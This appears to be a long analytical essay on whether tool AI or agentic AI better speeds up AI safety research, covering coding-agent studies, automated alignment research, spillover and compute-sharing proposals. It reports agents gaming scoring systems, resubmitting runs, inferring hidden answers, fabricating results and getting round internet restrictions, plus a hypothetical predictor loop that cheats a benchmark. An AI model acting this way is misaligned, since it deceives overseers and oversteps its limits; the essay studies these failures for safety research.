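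Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also covers only ability, not safety.

Many of the choices on Gwern's list don't require a preference about what happens in the world. A neural network can select which parts of a text to attend to, or which examples to learn from, without one. A ten-line program could run the search for the breaking point, and Scientist AI would choose informative experiments for people to carry out. So a non-agentic system could have some of the advantages Gwern attributes to agents, but it would still have to wait for people to act.

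### When is waiting for people expensive?

Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, compared it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a person to use or ignore. He suggested, in a passage Gwern quotes, that a very capable tool might help so much with making AI safe that earlier theoretical work on the problem would no longer matter. Gwern also cites a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, who argued that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

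Research is usually slower than trading, so delays caused by people may matter less. If an experiment takes 100 hours and a researcher needs two hours to choose the next one, removing her would speed up the cycle by only 2%. But if the experiment takes 30 minutes, removing her makes the cycle five times faster. Doing without agents therefore loses the most speed where experiments are short and a computer can score them, which is also where agents have done best.

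### Tools and agents in software development

The most direct comparisons come from software, because programmers have used both agents and non-agentic assistants. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students solve realistic programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions, and with OpenHands, an agent that ran and debugged the code itself. The students had 40 minutes with each.

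| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's own work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent halved the students' effort but didn't finish sooner, so they gained only if they had something else to do while it worked. Much of the effort saved was on chores, such as installing the right software. More than half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though with so few people that result could be chance. None of them had used a coding agent before, and the models date from spring 2025, so a practised user of a current agent would probably save more.

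In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Autocomplete, the simplest kind of tool AI, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by about 40%. With interactive and autonomous agents added, the increase was 180%. But autocomplete raised the number of software releases by only 10%, and all the tools together raised it by 30%. Moving from autocomplete to agents doubled the number of commits but increased releases by only about 18%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to the need for people to review the code and launch the product.

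An earlier study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), found even less benefit for projects that already used AI. It looked at open-source projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. Commits rose by 36% where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool, but by only 3%, indistinguishable from zero, where developers already worked in AI-assisted editors. The code became more complex in both groups, by 35% and 43%. The comparison is rough, because the second group had only 117 projects, which were generally more popular and busier, and some of their editors could already act as agents.

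These studies differ on how much more code people produce with agents, but neither of the two larger ones suggests that finished work grows nearly as fast as code does in the best-case figures. If safety research is similar, giving up agents slows it less than a count of experiments would suggest. None of the three studies covered safety research, though, and all of the tools used ordinary language models, not systems designed to have no goals.

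### Agents that beat two researchers

Anthropic has tried agents on safety research itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in 2026, gave them a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and the task is to train a stronger model from those labels so that it does as well as if the labels had been correct. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

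(trained model − weak model) / (model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the stronger one reaches 65% when trained on the weak model's labels but would reach 80% with correct labels, the method has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% within five days. They worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, shared findings and code on a forum, and cost about $18,000, which is cheap at $22 an hour. The comparison favors the agents, because two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 110 hours, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the difference in results is too large to dismiss.

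The agents' methods didn't always work on other data and models. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding data. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up this last test badly, but they also say the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

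The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They found shortcuts in the data that had nothing to do with the problem, kept lucky runs, and used feedback from the scoring system to work out some of the hidden answers. When the researchers patched their setup, the agents found new ways around it.

During development, Wen and colleagues also compared agents that chose their own steps with agents that had to plan, code, test and analyse in a fixed order. The agents with the fixed workflow did worse. Those that were free to choose would first run a quick, small experiment to see whether an idea's main assumption held. This is probably the closest safety research has come to testing Gwern's argument, and the result supports him. However, it comes from development logs rather than a full experiment, and the researchers don't say how large the difference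 was.

People still supplied the problem, the score and a different starting direction for each agent. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the real question is when machines will be able to propose research directions well, since proposing them was people's only meaningful contribution.

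### Ten known failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, suggests that agents can already do safety research on some problems. The study covered ten familiar faults in language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small model and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt.

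Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score for a benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the distance would score 25%, and one that closed 60%, 60% and 0% would score 0%. This stopped agents from concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and didn't let the agents copy answers from a stronger model.

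For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always worked in an automated audit, in which an AI tries to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour per agent, running all five for 48 hours would cost $960 in model use, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. Neither figure includes the computer chips used for training.

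Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, for good reasons:

- The researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result, while the agents could revise their methods after every test.
- On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. One neglected benchmark is enough to bring a score down to zero, and a researcher who had seen the first result might have fixed it.
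- The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best would still appear more than 2.5 standard deviations above average.

The experiment also addressed Clark's question about research directions. The agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own in another 30. The two groups did about equally well on these problems. But people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, which takes more judgement than choosing an idea.

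Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or tried to disguise a step that broke the rules. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for its fault. The low rate is encouraging, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The model that confirmed suspected cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have the same blind spots as the agents.

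In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, and the released model scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% may be too high. Anthropic says nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

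### Agents without a score to improve

Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus access to chips for experiments.

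The agent did all the engineering, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The graders found its initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

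The agents mostly had trouble with judgement. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

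There was no sign that the agents had faked results to make the papers more impressive. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught five cases of its helpers making up or misreporting results.

One part of the experiment favours tool AI. A separate AI reviewer saw only each finished draft and a review form, and never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later found, such as the hand-picked examples. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. A person who received the same reviews could have changed direction with days to spare. We can't tell how good the reviewer was, though, because both papers were bad and it may reject every paper.

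Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better. But the results fit well with the two Anthropic studies, in which people had already done the hardest part of the judging by choosing the score.

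### A hundred hours of research

A made-up example shows how this pattern could affect the speed-up factors. Suppose 100 hours of safety research consist of 60 hours of coding and experiments, 15 of reading and 25 of judgement, while 100 hours of capabilities research consist of 80, 10 and 10. Suppose also that a non-agentic tool makes coding and experiments twice as fast, and an agent makes them 20 times as fast. Both make reading three times as fast, and neither helps with judgement.

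| Hours of work | Safety, with a tool | Safety, with an agent | Capabilities, with a tool | Capabilities, with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and experiments | 30 | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| Reading | 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Judgement | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **60** | **33** | **53.3** | **17.3** |
| **Speed-up factor** | **1.67** | **3.0** | **1.88** | **5.8** |

Without agents, capabilities research would lose about two-thirds of its speed, and safety research a little under half. With agents, safety researchers still have 33 hours of work, 25 of which go to judgement. Even if code and reading took no time, safety researchers could work only four times as fast as without AI, compared with ten times for capabilities researchers.

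The agent's safety work also needs checking. If checking takes 15 hours, the total rises from 33 hours to 48, and a_s falls from 3.0 to about 2.1. If checking takes more than 27 hours, the tool is faster. The example assumes that a researcher using a tool checks its output as she goes, within the 30 hours. Capabilities researchers also have to check their agents' work, but they can do much of that by looking at a clear score.

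Fifteen hours is a guess, and the evidence on checking is mixed. In the 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues, students spent half as long directing and checking the agent as working with Copilot. At that rate, the agent would reduce the 30 hours of coding with a tool to 15, and a_s would be 2.2. Wen and colleagues, however, spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, though they expect checking to become harder if people keep selecting ideas only for their scores.

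A non-agentic helper could be as fast as the agent if it did what the tool does and also halved the 25 hours of judgement. The total would then be 47.5 hours, slightly less than with the agent and its 15 hours of checking. Nobody has shown that any AI can do this reliably for safety research.

The quality of the results matters too. With a speedup of 2.1 against the tool's 1.67, the agent produces 25% more research in the same time. That lead would disappear if a fifth of the agent's findings were wrong despite the checking and all of the tool's findings were sound.

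### If only safety researchers hold back

The outcome in this example is much worse if only safety researchers give up agents. Suppose that without AI, safety research would take eight years and developing the dangerous capability would take ten.

| Who uses agents? | a_s | a_c | Safety research finishes after | Dangerous capability arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field | 1.67 | 1.88 | 4.8 years | 5.3 years |
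| Both fields | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Both fields, with checking in safety research | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
| Only capabilities research | 1.67 | 5.8 | 4.8 years | 1.7 years |

Safety research finishes in time only if safety and capabilities researchers both do without agents. If only safety researchers do, they finish three years late and the capability arrives no later than it otherwise would. These figures assume that hours of work are the only source of delay. Slow experiments and queues for chips would make all the speed-ups smaller, probably more so in capabilities research.

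So a safety team has little reason to avoid agents just because it would like everyone to avoid them. It might still have reason to avoid them for jobs where an agent with a hidden goal could do the most damage, such as judging whether the next model is safe. For those jobs, losing speed may be worthwhile if a non-agentic system can give an answer that people can trust.

Agents have drawbacks that a count of hours leaves out. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, and both of its automated research projects used teams. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In September, it paused training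 and other tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to use them to remain. He calls relying on tools a highly unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage over everyone who doesn't. In the example, a company that broke an agreement to use only tools would do capabilities research about three times as fast as the companies that kept it.

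## Would the same tools speed up the building of agents?

An AI company that used only tools for its research could still use them to build agents. Through this spillover, a gain meant for safety research would speed up capabilities research. Developers could make the tool part of an agent, ask it how to build a better agent, or copy the methods that made the tool good. Copying is probably the hardest to prevent, because it doesn't require access to the tool.

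### Turning a predictor into an agent

Scientist AI would keep no memory between queries, so identical queries would get the same answer. An agent needs memory to keep track of its goal and what has happened so far. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a developer could supply this memory by feeding the system's answers and new observations into its next query.

Suppose an engineer wants to raise a coding model's score on a benchmark to 80% by Friday. She could write a short program that repeats four steps:

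1. Write down the goal and the results so far.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the model is to reach 80% after each of several possible actions.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record.

In symbols, the program chooses the action a that maximises

P(goal | record, a)

The predictor might assign 20% to adding more data, 35% to changing the learning rate and 30% to training longer, so the program changes the learning rate. If the score barely moves, the next query includes that result, and the predictor may now assign the highest percentage to training longer. The loop continues until the engineer stops it.

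The program could also cheat. If one possible action is to copy the answers from the benchmark's server, an honest predictor might give it a 95% chance of success, and the program would do it. A guardrail could use the same predictor to estimate harm and block the action, but only if the engineer included a guardrail and counted cheating as a harm. The record of the system's past answers also undoes one of the design's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues would keep references to the system out of its queries where possible, so that it couldn't infer its own situation, but the record is full of such references.

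Bengio and colleagues write that the 2026 safety guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They would put any agency in the scaffold, where others can audit it. In 2025 they suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached, would be a good starting point for safer general agents. They also warned that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent.

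It's unclear how good such an agent would be. With ten possible actions at each of five stages, there are 100,000 plans, and asking the predictor about all of them would be slow, so a developer would need another model to suggest a few promising actions. An agent that had learned good actions directly would probably be faster, although a company could train a fast model to imitate the slow system's choices. Converting a predictor raises a_c only if the resulting agent is better than the ones companies already have. Nobody has trained a full Scientist AI, so converting one doesn't raise a_c yet. If Bengio is right that the design could be more capable than current models, it could eventually raise a_c a lot.

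A predictor can also help agent developers without becoming an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using one to propose safe modifications and generate stress tests while an agent is being trained, and to check every action the agent takes afterwards. This would make agents safer, but it would also let companies release agents they would otherwise hold back.

A non-agentic predictor could also supply the score that fuzzy tasks lack. If it could estimate how likely a research plan is to succeed, developers could reward an agent for plans that the predictor rates highly. This wouldn't break Bengio's training rule, which applies to the predictor but not to other systems that learn from its answers.

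Narrow tools are much less useful in this way. A neuron labeller in a loop would only label more neurons.

### Asking how to build a better model

An engineer building agents can also ask a predictor which architecture or training method to try, and an honest answer would be as useful to her as to a safety researcher.

Bengio and colleagues want to ask their system whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. They think people may need a safe superintelligence to defend themselves against a rogue one. But a good explanation of how to build a safe superintelligence would probably contain much of what people would need to know to build any superintelligence.

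AI has already improved the training of AI. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had made a key calculation in Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Google calls AlphaEvolve an agent, but its language model only proposes changes to some code. An automatic test scores the changes, and a fixed program keeps the best versions and prompts the model for more. The language model could be an oracle that answers one question at a time.

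A 1% saving is small, since it shortens a 100-day training run by one day. But AlphaEvolve's success does show that capabilities researchers can benefit from an AI that only proposes answers, as long as they have a good way to test them. It doesn't show that a predictor could give good advice on fuzzy research questions, because AlphaEvolve works only on problems where answers can be scored automatically.

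Interpretability research on one kind of model has also helped people design another. Anthropic's researchers had described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this behaviour to test state-space models, a faster alternative to the transformer. Existing state-space models did badly at recalling and comparing earlier words, so the researchers designed one that could do both, H3, which predicted text almost as well as a transformer. Their largest models had only 2.7 billion parameters, and people did all the interpretability work.

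In a more recent example, Anthropic found faulty training data after Claude answered English questions in Russian. Fixing such faults improves the product, and natural language autoencoders could presumably also help find data that makes an agent give up too early.

Even so, interpretability probably helps safety researchers more, because capabilities researchers can often improve a model without knowing why a change works.

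### The dispute over conceptual reasoning

Conceptual reasoning is reasoning about questions where nobody has access to the right answer. Philosophy is the standard example, and many of the fuzzy tasks in alignment research are similar. Some safety researchers want to make AI better at this kind of reasoning, and Greenblatt and Stastny argue for this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They discuss agents that would take over nearly all safety work from people, including decisions about strategy, but a predictor that judges fuzzy claims would need much of the same skill.

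Their aim is to reach the point where AI can do all safety work earlier, relative to the point where AI becomes even more dangerous. They give three reasons:

- AI might be able to take over before it is good enough to automate safety research, though they think this unlikely.
- If AI is weak at conceptual reasoning, people may have to wait for a system that is more capable in general before they can hand over the work. Such a system is more likely to be scheming, and harder to oversee.
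- An earlier handover gives the AI more time to work on safety before other risks arrive.

The time available for safety research could be very short. Suppose a rival company is three months from building AI that rapidly improves itself, and that making such AI safe would take people 25 years. To finish the safety work first, they would need AI that did it 100 times as fast.

Redwood Research accepts that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. It therefore prefers to improve narrow skills, such as philosophy and good judgement under uncertainty, and sees little value in making AI generally more useful. Companies have weak short-term incentives to work on these skills because progress is hard to measure, so a safety project might make progress that wouldn't happen otherwise. A separate project is already trying to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning, mainly by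 getting more out of skills they already have. Its researchers also expect the work to help safety more than capabilities.

The main objection is that the same weaknesses in AI models hold back both safety research and the development of agents. Current models judge evidence poorly, reason badly about messy problems and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses affect an alignment researcher interpreting an honesty test as well as a capabilities researcher deciding which of ten expensive training runs to fund.

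Improvements on one narrow task also tend to carry over to others. Training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Chain-of-thought prompting, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, helped lead to today's reasoning models. A method that made AI better at philosophy might also make it better at planning research. Other developers might need only a vague description of the method to reproduce it.

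Supporters sometimes reply that capabilities research already attracts so much money that a small safety project won't make a difference to its pace. This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case. If conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and matters for building agents, then AI companies have missed an easy improvement, and a safety project might show them how to make it.

A further objection is that the obstacle to handing alignment research over to AI may be trust rather than skill. Companies may train AI to reason better anyway, or the ability may come with larger models, but nobody yet knows how to make an AI trustworthy enough to do the research unsupervised. On this view, safety researchers would do better to stop models from recognising tests, which seems just as useful for a handover and less likely to speed up agents. The critic making these arguments isn't certain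 that work on reasoning would do net harm, and would reconsider if someone showed that a narrow skill could improve without a more general method behind it.

The example of 100 hours of research shows why both sides are partly right. Agents did most of the coding, and judgement took 25 hours in safety research but only 10 in capabilities research. If better conceptual reasoning halved the time that judgement takes in both fields, it would save 12.5 hours in safety research and 5 in capabilities research.

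| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a_s | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| a_c | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Safety research finishes after | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Dangerous capability arrives after | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |

The improvement is fully usable in building agents too, but it still helps safety research more, because safety research involves more judgement. Safety research finishes five months after the capability arrives instead of eleven. But the capability arrives six months sooner, which leaves less time for any work that takes a fixed number of calendar years. If the improvement were useful only in safety research, the work would finish about a month before the capability arrived. Whether safety research finishes in time therefore depends heavily on how specific the improvement is to safety research.

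Redwood's proposals suggest that it would be difficult to improve AI only at safety research. They include training AI on forecasting, decisions in games and some kinds of research taste, then looking for tasks where the training also improves the skills needed for safety work. If training on games can improve alignment research, it could presumably improve capabilities research too. Research taste is also one of the skills agents lacked when they tried to write whole papers without a score to guide them.

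Bengio's project faces the same problem even if LawZero never releases a model. If separating claims from facts in the training data makes a predictor more accurate, a company could copy that step and then train the resulting predictor as an agent, ignoring the rule against rewarding consequences.

### When safety scores measure general ability

Safety projects can contribute to capabilities without anyone noticing if the scores they try to raise mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this was. The title refers to presenting improvements in capabilities as progress in safety.

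They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capabilities score, using a weighted sum with weights chosen to make the scores vary as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the models ranked in the same order on capabilities and safety, and −100% means that the order was reversed.

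| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers difficult science questions | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safety training | −31.4% |
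| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first five rows count as capabilities benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general ability, so a developer could raise scores on them just by training a larger model.

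QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight. Those researchers could reply that they can keep the model fixed and test whether a weaker judge can get correct answers out of it, rather than trying to raise the raw score. Ren and colleagues think rules like keeping the model fixed rarely last. For example, early researchers studying robustness to corrupted data used measures that controlled for general ability, but later ones drifted back to measures that didn't.

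The correlations are only indirect evidence of spillover. They show that more capable models do better on many safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. They do suggest that a project judged by TruthfulQA could succeed by making its model more capable overall. Even a benchmark that has a low correlation with general ability can be a poor test of safety.

The choice of measure can matter more than the subject. Calibration means that a model's answers are right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95%. But their Brier scores, which average the squared errors, are 0.24 and about 0.05. Lower is better, and the second model scores better because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. On a test of general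 knowledge, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure of calibration alone.

This distinction is important for Scientist AI. Training a predictor to indicate when its answers are uncertain would make it safer to rely on, with fairly little benefit to agent developers, whereas making it more knowledgeable would help both safety research and agent development. Bengio's training aims for both improvements at once, so anyone measuring its progress would need to report them separately.

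The study is now mainly of historical interest. The models it tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are more than two years old, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change. They left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. Some later work has better controls. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, for example, agents retrained the same small model to fix known faults, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged its general ability. To detect spillover, they would also have had to look for methods that improved that ability.

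### Which tools spill over least?

None of these studies measured how much a safety tool speeds up agent development, so the comparison below is a matter of judgement.

| Tool | As part of an agent | For capabilities questions | If others copy the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron labeller or activation oracle | Useful mainly for audits | Can help to find faults in training | Little benefit |
| Guardrail that predicts harm | Makes agents easier to release | Little use | Some benefit, if it judges fuzzy claims well |
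| Proof-writer | Helps coding agents write reliable software | Can check code and mathematics | Some benefit, if practice at proofs improves other reasoning |
| General predictor | Can choose an agent's actions | As useful as for safety questions | Large benefit, if the predictor is very accurate |

Tools that read a model's activations seem the least likely to speed up the building of agents. They provide information about that model's internal state, which safety researchers need more often than anyone else, and they can't plan or do much else when run in a loop. They help capabilities research mainly with debugging, which engineers can already do in other ways.

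It is less clear whether proof-writing AI would speed up the building of agents. Redwood Research suggests that making AI extremely good at proofs and a few areas of mathematics could greatly speed up formal safety work without raising the risks as much. A model that could only write proofs would fit this description. But most models that write verified code are general language models, and their developers can apply what they learn about training them to agents.

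The narrowest tools also don't help with the hardest part of safety research. In the 100-hour example, agents had already cut coding and experiments to three hours, so a tool that eliminated those three hours would raise a_s from 3.0 to only 3.3. Halving the 25 hours of judgement would raise it to 4.9, but that requires the kind of reasoning that agent developers also want.

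## What could direct the gains toward safety?

A tool that speeds up the judgement in safety research would probably speed up agent development too. To keep more of the gain for safety, companies or governments could control who uses a tool first, how much computing power each field gets and which questions the tool answers. Safety researchers could also make their own work easier to automate.

### Letting safety researchers go first

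The seven-factor forecast, which compared ten areas of research, suggested that a company could give each new model to its safety researchers a month before its capabilities researchers get it. The company could do this alone, and it would lower a_c slightly without changing a_s.

Suppose the company finishes a new model every four months, and each model makes research 25% faster than the last. If capabilities researchers get each model a month late, they spend one month in four using the previous model, at 80% of the speed the new one would allow. Their average speed is 95% of what it would have been, so the company loses about 18 days of capabilities progress a year.

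AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative plan for US regulation, suggests a much longer delay. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research and development. In the example, capabilities researchers would be two or three models behind, and their average speed would fall to 61% of what it would be without the delay. If AI otherwise sped up both fields equally, a_s would be about 1.6 times a_c, above the ratio of 1.5 that safety research needed in the earlier race.

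This assumes that safety researchers can still use the newest models. AI Futures Project would like to exempt them, but only if the exemption doesn't make the rule too complicated or too easy to cheat. An engineer could describe work on an agent's reliability as safety research, and auditors would have to decide whether it was. Slower capabilities research would also mean fewer new models, so safety researchers would see the models they use improve more slowly.

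Giving safety researchers early access to a new model has another drawback. If the model is scheming, they would be relying on it before anyone had studied it for long. An AI without goals would be much better suited to early access.

### The 20% that never arrived

In July 2023, OpenAI launched a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling superintelligent AI. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to that amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

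One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant very different things:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The percentages are of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total doubled every year, an even 5% a year would be only about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety rather than to this team, which would let it count other teams' work.

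If OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have raised a_s. To hold a company to such a promise, outsiders would need to know which chips and what period it covers, and what counts as safety research. They would also need access to the company's records.

### Shares that outsiders can check

AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to 25%. A company could also donate this computing power to safety non-profits.

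Because most projects mix safety and capabilities research, companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the reserved chips, with a few approved exceptions. A company that used these chips for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with extensive internal access would mainly have to check that companies had published everything.

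Publication could also make the experiments less useful for safety. Companies might leave out their best code to avoid revealing it, and results from older code may not apply to their newest models. The plan also accounts for safety research that advances capabilities. In one scenario, companies use 70% of their computing power for customers, 25% for safety and 5% for capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, effectively doubling the computing power used for capabilities.

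The effect of a larger share depends on how much each field needs computing power. Suppose Anthropic raised safety's share of its research computing power from 6%, its estimate for one week in July, to 25%, and took the difference from capabilities research. In the earlier formula, a field's speed grows with its computing power C as

C^(1 − γ)

With the made-up γ of 0.8 for safety and Redwood's guess of 0.43 for capabilities, safety research would go 1.33 times as fast and capabilities research 0.88 times as fast. This would have the same effect on the race as raising the ratio of a_s to a_c by half. If the chips came from customers instead, capabilities research wouldn't slow down, and the effect would be the same as raising the ratio by only a third. The benefit to safety is probably larger than this, because extra chips can also run more AI helpers.

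Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking chips from capabilities research with taking them from customers. Taking them from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better AI. If customers would value better AI highly, it is better to take the chips from customers now. Otherwise, it is better to take some from capabilities research as well.

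In the model's baseline, taking chips from customers and spending heavily on safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with. The total hazard, H, falls by a little under half in both cases, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

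That is more encouraging than the earlier race, where a higher a_s couldn't get the inspection agency ready in time. But the model assumes that computing power spent on safety builds knowledge that lowers the risk. If researchers can't tell good safety research from bad, the same computing power will produce less of that knowledge.

Under other proposals, companies would shift resources only once AI is more dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources to other uses, such as research that makes automation safer. ptd (2026) proposes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies commit to using 25% of their compute for safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores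 169.

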